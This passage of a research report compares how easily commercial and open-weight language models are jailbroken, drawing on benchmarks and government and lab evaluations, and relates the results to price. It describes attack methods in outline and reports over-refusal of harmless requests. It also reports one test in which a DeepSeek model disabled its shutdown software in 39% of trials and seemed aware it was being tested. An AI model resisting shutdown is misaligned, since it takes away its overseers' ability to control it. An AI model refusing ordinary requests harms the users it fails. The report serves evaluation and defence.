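Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models are cheap, Chinese and open-weight, the kind often assumed to be vulnerable. All five with at least 4 billion parameters, including the two in the table, scored between 98.57 and 99.46, slightly ahead of Claude Haiku 4.5. Qwen3.5-9B, the smaller of the two in the table, scored more than eight points higher than GPT-5 mini, although its list price in the *Switchcraft* study described earlier was lower than that of GPT-5 nano, a smaller model than mini.

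The setup should, if anything, have favoured the closed models. Deniz and colleagues accessed these through the providers' usual services and left the content filters on. They ran most of the open-weight models on their own machines, where no outside host could add filters.

DeepSeek-R1, which is also Chinese and open-weight, scored 51.79, much closer to what many people expect of such models. But GPT-4o, a closed American model, did no better, and Meta's open-weight Llama3.3-70B did worse. In this benchmark, being cheap, Chinese and open-weight did not predict whether a model ranked near the top or the bottom.

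The benchmark also can't show whether expensive models are harder to jailbreak. Apart from GPT-4o, its closed models are mostly their developers' smaller or faster versions, so it mainly compares cheap models with one another. It does show that cheap models can differ by 50 points.

Most of that difference comes from PAIR, the adaptive test, on which Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 76 points apart. On the other two tests they averaged 95.5 and 99.7, respectively, which would make them look almost equally robust. On the Jailbroken test alone, eight of the eleven models in the table scored above 94.

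The low scorers still handled most harmful requests safely when no jailbreak was used. On the benchmark's separate safety tests, most of which pose harmful requests or toxic prompts without these jailbreaks, DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.4 and GPT-4o scored 97.5. In the MLCommons benchmark's terms, both had a low baseline and a high ASR. A buyer who tested only with plain requests would have rated them as safe as Claude Haiku 4.5, which scored 97.0.

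### What near-perfect scores may hide

Qwen3.5-27B may have earned its score of 99.46 for resisting jailbreaks by refusing requests that sound risky, even harmless ones. OR-Bench, another test in the collection, sends models harmless requests that touch on sensitive subjects and measures how often they respond appropriately. Qwen3.5-27B did so 43.15% of the time, compared with 80.74% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 91.21% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-OSS-120B, which also resisted most jailbreaks, did so only 14.78% of the time.

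Across all the models, those that resisted jailbreaks better tended to refuse more harmless requests, though the correlation was only moderate (−0.39). Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted almost every attack in the test and still answered most sensitive but harmless questions. For a firm with a customer chatbot, answering those questions could matter more than Qwen's extra point on the jailbreak tests.

Qwen3.5's strong resistance to the three jailbreak tests evidently did not extend to every kind of unwanted output. On a test of toxicity in generated text, Qwen3.5-27B scored 31.40, against 94.93 for Claude Haiku 4.5. On a set of prompts from OpenAI's moderation work, it scored 42.15, against 92.15 for Haiku.

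The test procedure may also have raised Qwen3.5's scores. Deniz and colleagues limited each response to 2,048 tokens. A model that reasons at length could reach this limit before giving its answer, leaving the judge nothing harmful to mark down. Nothing in the paper shows that this happened to Qwen3.5, but it is worth checking before anyone relies on the result, especially since the scores jump from 62.8 for the version with 2 billion parameters to 98.6 for the one with 4 billion. Deniz and colleagues think patterns of this kind arise because very small models lack the capacity to learn complex safety behaviour.

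Another weakness of a fixed collection of public attacks is that developers can prepare for it. All three attack methods come from papers that had appeared by 2024, and the harmful requests come from AdvBench, a widely used public dataset. Ordinary safety training may include the same requests or close relatives of them, so a developer could benefit without cheating. The older models in the table had less opportunity to learn from these papers than the newer ones.

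Deniz and colleagues compare current safety training to overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely to cope with new ones. They base this on how unevenly models perform within a single test. On the jailbreak tests, a model's best and worst categories of attack were 47 points apart on average, the widest gap of the nine areas measured. A model that resists one style of jailbreak may therefore fail against another that the benchmark leaves out.

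The benchmark also ran each prompt once and only in English, whereas a real attacker can keep trying. In Cisco's multi-turn attacks, the attacker can also build on what the model has already said. Qwen3.5's scores are strong evidence against the claim that cheap Chinese open-weight models are always easy to jailbreak, but weaker evidence that Qwen3.5 would withstand a skilled attacker with a new method.

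### Smaller and larger models from one developer

In Cisco's multi-turn test, the cheaper models in a developer's range were not consistently easier to jailbreak than the expensive ones. GPT-5.4 had an attack success rate (ASR) of 24.68%, about twice that of the cheaper GPT-5.4 Mini (12.18%) and GPT-5.4 Nano (12.61%). Among Anthropic's 4.5 models, ASR rose as price fell, from 11.16% for Opus to 12.97% for Sonnet and 13.53% for Haiku, but these differences are too small to mean much. In the 4.6 generation, Opus had a higher ASR than the cheaper Sonnet, at 16.20% against 13.36%.

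Deniz and colleagues' results cover longer ranges. Their open-weight families do not come with prices, but size can serve as a rough substitute for price. It is a less reliable substitute for models that are not dense, such as Gemma4-26B and the two largest Qwen3.5 models.

| Family | Sizes, in billions of parameters | Jailbreak scores, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (Google) | 2, 4, 26, 31 | 45.6, 52.9, 72.7, 73.6 |
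| Gemma 3 (Google) | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 53.5, 49.2, 49.7, 48.0 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 67.6, 58.3, 55.4, 47.8 |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 20, 120 | 87.7, 91.9 |
| Qwen3.5 (Alibaba) | 0.8, 2, 4, 9, 27, 35, 122 | 54.5, 62.8, 98.6, 98.8, 99.5, 98.7, 99.2 |

Larger Gemma 4 models resisted jailbreaks better, while larger Llama 3 models resisted them worse. Resistance hardly changed with size among Gemma 3 models above the smallest, or among Qwen3.5 models from 4 billion to 122 billion parameters. A buyer therefore could not count on a larger model in the same family for more protection. Differences between families are often bigger than those within them. For example, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS scored nearly 40 points higher than the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

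Llama's downward slope may partly reflect the smaller models' limited ability. A model with one billion parameters might fail to decode a disguised request, or might give an answer too confused to count as harmful, and either failure would raise its score. The Llama models also come from three successive releases, so they differ in more than size.

Results were similarly mixed in an earlier benchmark of closed and open-weight models sold through commercial services. For *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) sent 250 prompts to each of 20 models between May 21 and June 9, 2025. He works for Aymara, which makes the testing software he used. The software generated prompts to test ten policies, on subjects ranging from illegal activities and self-harm to copyright and professional advice, and scored the responses. Contreras dropped 24 prompts that the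 software had scored inconsistently. On a sample of 226 responses, its scores matched a human rater's 93% of the time.

The average model gave a safe response 73.2% of the time. Claude Haiku 3.5 came first with 86.2%, and Command R, from the Canadian company Cohere, came last with 52.4%. The smaller models kept up with their larger siblings:

| Developer | Mean safety score, larger to smaller model |
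|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 86.0%; Claude Haiku 3.5: 86.2% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 85.5%; GPT-4.1 Mini: 83.1%; GPT-4.1 Nano: 85.3% |
| Amazon | Nova Premier: 85.6%; Nova Pro: 77.4%; Nova Lite: 78.8% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 75.5%; Gemini 2.5 Flash: 78.5% |
| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 2: 69.7%; Mistral Small: 70.3% |

Across these ranges, the smaller model scored higher in five of nine comparisons between models from the same developer. Most of the gaps were tiny. Only Nova Premier outscored smaller models from the same developer by more than three points.

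After Contreras corrected for the number of comparisons, no two of the 20 models differed significantly, not even the first and last in the ranking. He recorded the exact version of every model, so one could calculate ρ using mid-2025 list prices, but the result would mean little because a rank correlation treats every small gap as a real difference in order.

The scores also depend heavily on what the policies forbid. The models gave safe responses to 91.8% of the prompts about malicious use, the policy that covers phishing emails, but to only 24.3% of those about privacy and impersonation. The latter policy forbids writing in the voice of a public figure, though a developer might regard that as harmless satire. Many of the other prompts are direct questions, with no attempt to get around a refusal. Like Lumen-bench, this test is therefore a better measure of how models handle openly questionable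 requests than of how well they resist jailbreaks.

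## Head-to-head tests of Chinese open-weight and American closed models

One small test contributed much to the belief that cheap Chinese models have weak safeguards. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that reportedly cost about $6 million to train. Later that month, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported jailbreaking it on all 50 harmful requests they tried. Later tests mostly confirm that DeepSeek's models are easy to jailbreak, but they give much less support to the idea that a low price is the reason.

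### The Cisco–Penn test

The researchers drew 50 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. For each request, an algorithm searched for a prompt that would get the model to help. The attack success rate (ASR) was the percentage of requests for which the search succeeded. Software checked the answers for refusals, and people verified the jailbreaks.

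The 50 prompts in the test were harmful requests, and the algorithm supplied the jailbreaks. Fortune (2025) mistakenly described the prompts themselves as common jailbreaks. An ASR of 100% therefore doesn't mean that R1 helps whenever someone asks for something harmful. In aiXamine, it safely handled most requests that didn't include a jailbreak.

Cisco published the other models' results as a chart, and press reports give most of the figures. Futurism reports 96% for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 26% for OpenAI's o1-preview, and Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* reports 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* gives a rate of 86% for "GPT 1.5 Pro", which is not a real model. Readers' comments on the chart suggest that the model was GPT-4o.

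| Model | Access | ASR | Requests jailbroken, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | open-weight | 100% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | open-weight | 96% | 48 |
| GPT-4o (probably) | closed | 86% | 43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed | 36% | 18 |
| o1-preview | closed | 26% | 13 |

Llama was almost as easy to jailbreak as R1, whose 100% attack success rate made the headlines. Only two of the 100 searches on the two models failed, both on Llama. Two failures distributed at random would fall on the same model about half the time, so this difference could easily be chance. But the gap between R1 and o1-preview is far too large to be chance.

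Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cost-efficient training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". It named three methods: reinforcement learning, in which rewards shape the model's behaviour; chain-of-thought self-evaluation, in which the model checks its own reasoning; and distillation, in which a large model trains a smaller one. Capacity Media simplified this explanation to a smaller training budget, which is close to the popular inference that cheaper models are less safe.

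Cisco and Penn compared finished products from companies that differ in data, staff, safety policy and much else, so their test could not have shown whether a particular training method weakens safeguards. That would require comparing two versions of the same model, one trained with the method and one without.

The results also don't fit the suggestion well. The only other reasoning model in the test, o1-preview, had the lowest ASR. Llama 3.1 was not a reasoning model and came from a well-funded company, yet it did almost as badly as R1. Cisco describes DeepSeek as using distillation to make smaller models from the full-size R1, so distillation could not have weakened the full-size model. The post doesn't say which size the team tested.

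DeepSeek may have put less work into safety training. Hartford, a critic of the US government's later evaluation, takes this view and calls it "a resource issue", but he gives no figures for what any company spent.

### CAISI's evaluation and its cost finding

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published its own comparison on September 30, 2025. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528, and V3.1) against four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4).

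When CAISI added a common jailbreak to openly malicious requests, DeepSeek's R1-0528 went along with 94% of them, while the American reference models did so for only 8%. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports similar rates for public jailbreak prompts about phishing, malware and other restricted uses, with DeepSeek models responding to 95–100% and the American models to 5–12%.

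Among the American models, gpt-oss is the most interesting for a test of price because it is cheap and open-weight. But NIST's announcement does not say which of the four models produced the 8%. If gpt-oss was one of them, a cheap open-weight model resisted a jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek's models. If it was not, the test compared Chinese open-weight models with American closed ones, and it cannot separate the effect of the developer's country from the effect of open weights. Hartford calls gpt-oss-120b "hilariously easy to jailbreak", again without data, although it resisted most of aiXamine's jailbreaks.

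CAISI also ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own machines, according to Ticong, so the result excludes any filters in DeepSeek's own service. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed, so CAISI could reach them only through a service, where filters may have been running. Any such filters could account for some of the gap between 94% and 8%. The comparison is still the right one for a firm that hosts DeepSeek itself and adds no filters.

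CAISI compared GPT-5 mini with DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on 13 benchmarks and found that GPT-5 mini cost 35% less on average, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). Ticong explains that DeepSeek had lower list prices but not a lower total bill once CAISI counted retries and tool calls. CAISI chose a smaller American model to match V3.1's performance and acknowledged the limits of such a pairing, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

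The model with weaker safeguards therefore seems to have cost more per task. This is an inference, because the cost figure is for V3.1 and the 94% figure is for R1-0528. R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most secure model, so V3.1 presumably did no better. GPT-5 mini may not have been one of the reference models in the jailbreak comparison, but it did far better than R1 on aiXamine's jailbreak tests. A buyer who chose V3.1 for its lower list price could have ended up with both a higher bill and weaker safeguards.

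The evaluation also tested agent hijacking, which works like the prompt injections described earlier. Agents built on R1-0528 followed the attackers' instructions 12 times as often as those built on the American frontier models.

DeepSeek released V3.2 the same week the evaluation appeared (Tom's Hardware, 2025), which made the evaluation out of date almost immediately. CAISI had also been slow to release some of its evidence. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that it tested R1 within a week of the model's release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months.

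### DeepSeek V4

The cost comparison reversed with DeepSeek's next generation. In April 2026 CAISI tested V4 Pro, the more expensive relative of the V4-Flash model that the small firm is considering for its chatbot. CAISI (2026) looked for an American model that was not much worse or much more expensive per token, and found only GPT-5.4 mini. Counting only tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% below GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% above it.

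List prices alone would not have settled which of the two is cheaper:

| | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Output, per million tokens | $3.48 | $4.50 |
| Blended, 0.25 input and 0.75 output | $3.05 | $3.56 |
| Blended, 0.75 input and 0.25 output | $2.18 | $1.69 |

V4 Pro is cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini when input makes up less than about 51% of the tokens. Above that share, GPT-5.4 mini is cheaper.

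CAISI's report on V4 Pro covers ability and cost but gives no results on jailbreaks. Ten days later, FAR.AI published *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), which tested the model with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. V4 Pro refused every direct request, but under three kinds of attack it complied with 98–100% of the requests in every field. The average compliance rates for the three attacks were 100%, 99.6% and 99.6%.

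Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's official service, and any filters DeepSeek runs there did not stop these attacks. This removes one doubt about CAISI's earlier result.

One of the three was a jailbreak already published for V3.2, and it worked on V4-Pro unchanged. Training a model to resist a published attack is probably one of the cheaper safety measures a developer can take. That this one still worked therefore looks more like a matter of priorities than of money, although FAR.AI did not have access to DeepSeek's budget or its reasons.

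FAR.AI did not run the same attacks on an American model, so its test shows that V4-Pro is weak but not how much stronger GPT-5.4 mini would be. Combined with CAISI's two cost comparisons, the test still provides some evidence about price. DeepSeek's best model cost more per task than its American counterpart in 2025 and usually cost less in 2026, but DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak both times. If low prices weakened safeguards, one might expect some sign of better safeguards when DeepSeek was the more expensive option. Two generations from one developer are limited evidence, but they suggest that something about DeepSeek, rather than price, explains the weakness.

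DeepSeek's models give no reason to think that a more expensive model is harder to jailbreak. At the prices CAISI used, V4 Pro costs about 12 times as much as V4-Flash for both input and output, yet attackers still jailbroke V4 Pro almost every time. FAR.AI did not test V4-Flash.

### Qwen, GLM and Kimi

Results for Chinese developers other than DeepSeek are more varied. Stanford's HELM project runs standard safety tests on many models. The Future of Life Institute summarizes the results, including those for Chinese models, in *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) and *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025). The first includes a score for HarmBench, the collection that Cisco and Penn used. The second covers content safety, operational risks, and risks to society and to people's rights. In both, 1 is the safest possible score.

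| Model | Country and access | HarmBench | HELM AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | US, closed | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US, closed | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3-235B | China, open-weight | not tested | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US, closed | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US, open-weight | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | China, open-weight | not tested | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek R1 | China, open-weight | 0.47 | 0.48 |
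| Grok-4 | US, closed | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The American closed models take the first two places and the last. Grok-4, which was not a cheap model, scored below R1 on both tests, and Qwen3-235B scored above Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding three more American models to a comparison of R1, GPT-5 and Claude makes it much harder to conclude that Chinese open-weight models are much less safe. However, the summaries give a single score per test and do not separate plain requests from jailbreaks.

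Cisco's earlier test of open-weight models, *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), included three Chinese models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM-4.5-Air), but a French model, Mistral Large-2, did worst in conversations.

CAISI's fullest published test of a Chinese model's safeguards was of GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI wrote 30 openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. It gave them to each model first without a jailbreak, then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. This is a harder test than using the same jailbreak on every model.

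GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times. CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, because a jailbroken model can comply with a request without giving useful information. The most effective jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. CAISI concluded that the model appeared "potentially more robust" against jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

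GLM-5.2 did less well in the rest of the assessment. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often and in more detail than the American ones. It also never refused in ten tasks that involved writing working exploits for software flaws but stated no openly malicious purpose. A model that refuses plainly criminal requests may still do similar work when the request doesn't mention a crime.

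CAISI tested the American models with their full public safeguards, including classifiers that screen for dangerous subjects. It ran the Chinese models without any such additions, as a company hosting them itself might, and warns that results could differ on the developers' own services. The gap in biology may therefore come more from the American companies' classifiers than from better refusal training.

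Much less is known about how Moonshot AI's Kimi models resist jailbreaks. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it reported on ability and political censorship but not on jailbreaks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits or attack a simulated company network. The test could not show whether Kimi K3's safeguards were weaker than those of the American models, because the two institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure their full ability. Anzen Research warns that some of the refusal figures in its own audit of Kimi K3 reflect the provider's filters as well as the model.

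Ubicloud, a cloud company, compared Claude Opus 4.8 with three open-weight models and found Claude more robust. Part of the gap came from the models' visible thinking. In some responses, the final answer was a refusal or stayed on task, but the thinking before it contained the forbidden material. A judge that reads only the final answer would count those responses as refusals, so published attack success rates may be too low for models that show their thinking.

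Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which beat Claude Haiku 4.5 on aiXamine's jailbreak tests, also does well in tests by F5 (2026). Three large versions score between 88.06 and 92.37 on F5's CASI index of resistance to common attacks, above most of the closed models F5 tested. F5 also found that models with only one or two billion parameters have no safety behaviour. This makes it more likely that the smallest Qwen3.5 models really are weaker, and that aiXamine's limit on response length did not cause the jump in its scores.

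F5 also publishes enough to work out what its models cost. Its August 2026 leaderboard gives GPT-5.4 Mini a CASI score of 92.37 and a Cost of Security of 5.68. Multiplying 5.68 by 0.9237 gives 5.25, which is the sum of the model's list prices for a million input tokens ($0.75) and a million output tokens ($4.50). The same calculation gives prices for its neighbours in the ranking:

| Model | Developer | CASI score | Input plus output price |
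|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic (US) | 97.62 | $12.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic (US) | 97.40 | $6.00 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Nvidia (US) | 94.65 | $3.35 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba (China) | 93.18 | $4.20 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI (US) | 92.37 | $5.25 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | OpenAI (US) | 91.68 | $1.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI (US) | 90.56 | $14.00 |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax (China) | 89.79 | $1.50 |

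GPT-5.6 Terra, the most expensive model in the table, scores below Qwen3.5-397B, which costs less than a third as much. MiniMax M3 scores less than a point below Terra at about a ninth of the price. On F5's other index, ARS, gpt-oss-120b scores 86.27 at a calculated price of $0.75, and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 88.71 at $30. Like F5's top ten, these figures leave out the weakest models, so they show only that some cheap models are robust by F5's standard.

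### Responses from China

DeepSeek says it evaluates its models for safety, attacks them to find weaknesses and runs internal risk-management systems, according to Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), an Arabic news report. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that a figure in DeepSeek's own technical papers shows a jailbreak rate up to three times as high as those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek claims that a "risk control system" has solved the problem.

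The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, tried this on DeepSeek's website and easily jailbroke the model, even though the system was presumably running there. It also easily jailbroke Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max. OpenAI had blocked the method long before and closed the group's accounts after a single attempt. The group gives no success rates, so its trials are anecdotal, but they agree with FAR.AI's results on DeepSeek's service.

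Outsiders can rarely check such claims against the developers' own test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of those had results published at or before launch. The companies may have tested more models privately, and SemiAnalysis gives no comparable figure for American developers.

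China's government has not produced an equivalent of CAISI's tests. Its counterpart to the American and British institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association's main job was to represent China abroad, and that it did not appear equipped to test frontier models itself.

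In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a private Chinese group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 tests on DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. It used the public service and received no money or special access from DeepSeek. The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several of the tests, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that it approached or matched leading closed models in some areas.

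Fangcun mostly tested whether an agent stays under control, rather than whether it resists jailbreaks. For example, when warned that it was about to be shut down, V4.1 Flash disabled the shutdown software in 39% of trials, but in only 2% when its instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun says the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. The results suggest that DeepSeek has improved some of a low-cost model's safety behaviour, but they do not suggest that FAR.AI's attacks would now fail.

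Huawei and Zhejiang University produced their own version of R1, DeepSeek-R1-Safe. According to Ticong, Huawei says the model blocks nearly all common threats and resists jailbreaks better. An independent test of that claim would come closer to answering Cisco's question than the Cisco–Penn comparison did, because it could compare two versions of the same cheaply trained model. If R1-Safe passes, the training methods that made R1 cheap did not rule out strong safeguards.

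## Measurements of how much effort it takes to break a model

An attack success rate (ASR) of 100% shows that attackers can break a model, but not how long it takes them. If each attempt has a 1-in-100 chance of working on one model and a 1-in-10,000 chance on another, a persistent attacker will break both, but the first takes 100 attempts on average and the second takes 10,000. The difference matters because most attackers have limited time and money, and a provider may ban them before they succeed. Some evaluators therefore measure effort in hours or dollars.

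### Ten minutes or seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, looks for universal jailbreaks in new models, often together with the developers. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about that work, said that his team had broken every model it had tried. What varied was the time it took:

| Comparison | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | about 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
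| Recent models from different providers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| One model: other harmful requests against biological misuse | about 10 minutes | about 5 hours |

A test that asked only whether the team succeeded would have given all of these the same result.

Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". The team broke the first model in the table with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes reflect the team's knowledge as well as the model's weakness. The attackers also improve from year to year, so an hour of their work in 2025 is hard to compare with an hour in 2023.

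Davies doesn't name the models, so nobody can match these times to prices. The last row is still relevant to price because both times come from the same model, whose resistance varied about thirtyfold between kinds of request at the same price. He attributes the difference to companies' work on a narrow set of dangerous requests.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

FAR.AI, which also broke DeepSeek V4 Pro, measures effort in dollars and names the models it tests. Its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared four closed flagship models in July 2026: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The researchers used the developers' own services, so the test included any filters there.

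The requests covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each field had 72 requests. Half were openly malicious, and half asked for technical information that would be dangerous whatever the stated purpose.

The researchers built the attacks from 67 components of known jailbreaks, which they collected mostly from public sources. These components can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500.

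Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the attacks were tested in stages. Each attack was first tried on eight requests per field. If it worked on at least half of them, it was tried on 24 new ones, and if it worked on at least half of those, it was tried on all 72. An attack that passed the 75% threshold at this last stage, about 54 requests, counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and field.

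| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Cost to jailbreak by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above about $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above about $14,000 |

More than three-quarters of the expert's attacks worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one field, and nearly half worked on Gemini 3.1 Pro. None worked on the other two models.

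The four models differed much less without jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues sent each model the 360 requests in plain form, ten times each, and counted a request if the model helped with it at least once. Grok 4.5 helped with 15 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none.

The result for the two strongest models does not contradict Davies. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which require more resources but can be especially effective against well-defended models. Davies's team looks for new attacks full time, and it was testing earlier models.

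### From a search to a dollar figure

The $58 and $278 are averages:

cost to jailbreak = money spent on the search ÷ universal jailbreaks found

Multiplying back, the random search cost roughly $3,650 on Grok 4.5 (63 × $58) and $5,000 on Gemini 3.1 Pro (18 × $278).

When a search finds nothing, the formula would divide by zero, so FAR.AI estimates a lower bound instead. Suppose a share *p* of all the possible attacks would work. The chance that 1,000 random ones all fail is (1 − *p*)^1,000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 1,000. After 1,000 failures one can therefore be 95% confident that *p* is no higher than that. In simplified form, the lower bound treats the search as if it had found three jailbreaks:

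lower bound = money spent on the search ÷ 3

If a $6,000 search found 20 jailbreaks, the cost would be $300 per jailbreak. If it found none, the lower bound on that cost would be $2,000. A search twice as long that still found nothing would double the bound, so the bound depends on how long the evaluator searched as well as how hard the model is to break. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 both have a lower bound of about $14,200, but one could be far harder to break than the other.

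That bound is also suspiciously uniform across models. Timm and colleagues give the same $14,200 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, the only field where they found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. Their full method includes the cost of each attempt, and Grok's tokens are much cheaper than Fable's, so one would expect different bounds. The figure is safer to read as a rough common limit than as an estimate for each model.

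The full method replaces the simple average with a product:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attacks tried before one succeeds × attempts per attack

The cost estimate also corrects for near-identical jailbreaks and assumes the attacker wants about 100 trials before trusting an attack. Outside biology, the estimated cost is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the field. An attacker who skips the cheap first round of screening would pay several times more.

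The two methods disagree about where Grok 4.5 is weakest. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says that a universal jailbreak for cyberattacks cost $24, less than in any other field. The full method gives $206 for cyberattacks, the highest of the four fields in which Grok was jailbroken. The ranking of the models is much more consistent. Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their method, and Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break every time, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

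The cost of jailbreaking a model depends partly on the price per attempt, which in turn depends on the model's list price. If two models are equally robust but one charges twice as much per token, that model costs twice as much to jailbreak. Gemini 3.1 Pro cost 4.8 times as much to break as Grok 4.5. Fewer successful attacks account for a factor of 3.5, and a more expensive search accounts for the remaining 1.4. The number of jailbreaks found doesn't depend on list price in this way, so it is the better measure to compare with price.

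Neither measure shows how much a jailbreak would help an attacker, because FAR.AI did not check whether the answers were correct. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has drafted a rating system for jailbreaks. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft gives the highest priority to what the attacker gains, and scores how easy a jailbreak is to find as one of four components.

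### The judge's misses

FAR.AI used GPT-5.4 mini to score each response on how fully it helped, whether it addressed the request, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A response had to pass on all three.

Five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 responses by hand to check the judge. After they had reviewed the disagreements without seeing the earlier verdicts, the judge matched their labels in 89.0% of cases. It counted 8 of 354 failed attacks as successes (a false-positive rate of 2.3%) and missed 58 of 246 successes (a false-negative rate of 23.6%).

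Missing this many successes matters because an attack must score at least 75% to qualify. If the judge made errors at the same rates on every attack, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score only 69%. An attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach 75%. In biology, where the judge missed 20 of 60 successes, even an attack that worked every time would score 67%.

The errors can't really be that even, since ten attacks qualified in biology against Grok 4.3, an older model. But the published counts are probably too low, and the clean biology results for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are less reliable than they look.

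The jailbreaks that the judge missed probably did not cause the gap between the models. The human labellers also read 200 randomly chosen responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the two developers whose models did best, and found no successful jailbreaks.

### Four prices

FAR.AI does not publish list prices with its results, but other sources give them for the time of the test. *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, 2026) lists three of the four prices as of July 17, the week FAR.AI finished testing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* gives the fourth, a launch price from June.

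| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Blended price | Universal jailbreaks found, of 1,500 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $2 | $6 | $5.00 | 448 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 | $12 | $9.50 | 249 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 | $23.75 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | $40.00 | 0 |

The rank correlation between blended price and jailbreaks found is −0.95, far stronger than the −0.378 in Lumen-bench, but it is based on only four models, too few to be strong evidence that expensive models are harder to break. There are six ways to choose two models out of four, so the two weakest would also be the two cheapest one time in six by chance. The full pattern, in which the cheaper of those two is also the weaker, would occur by chance one time in twelve.

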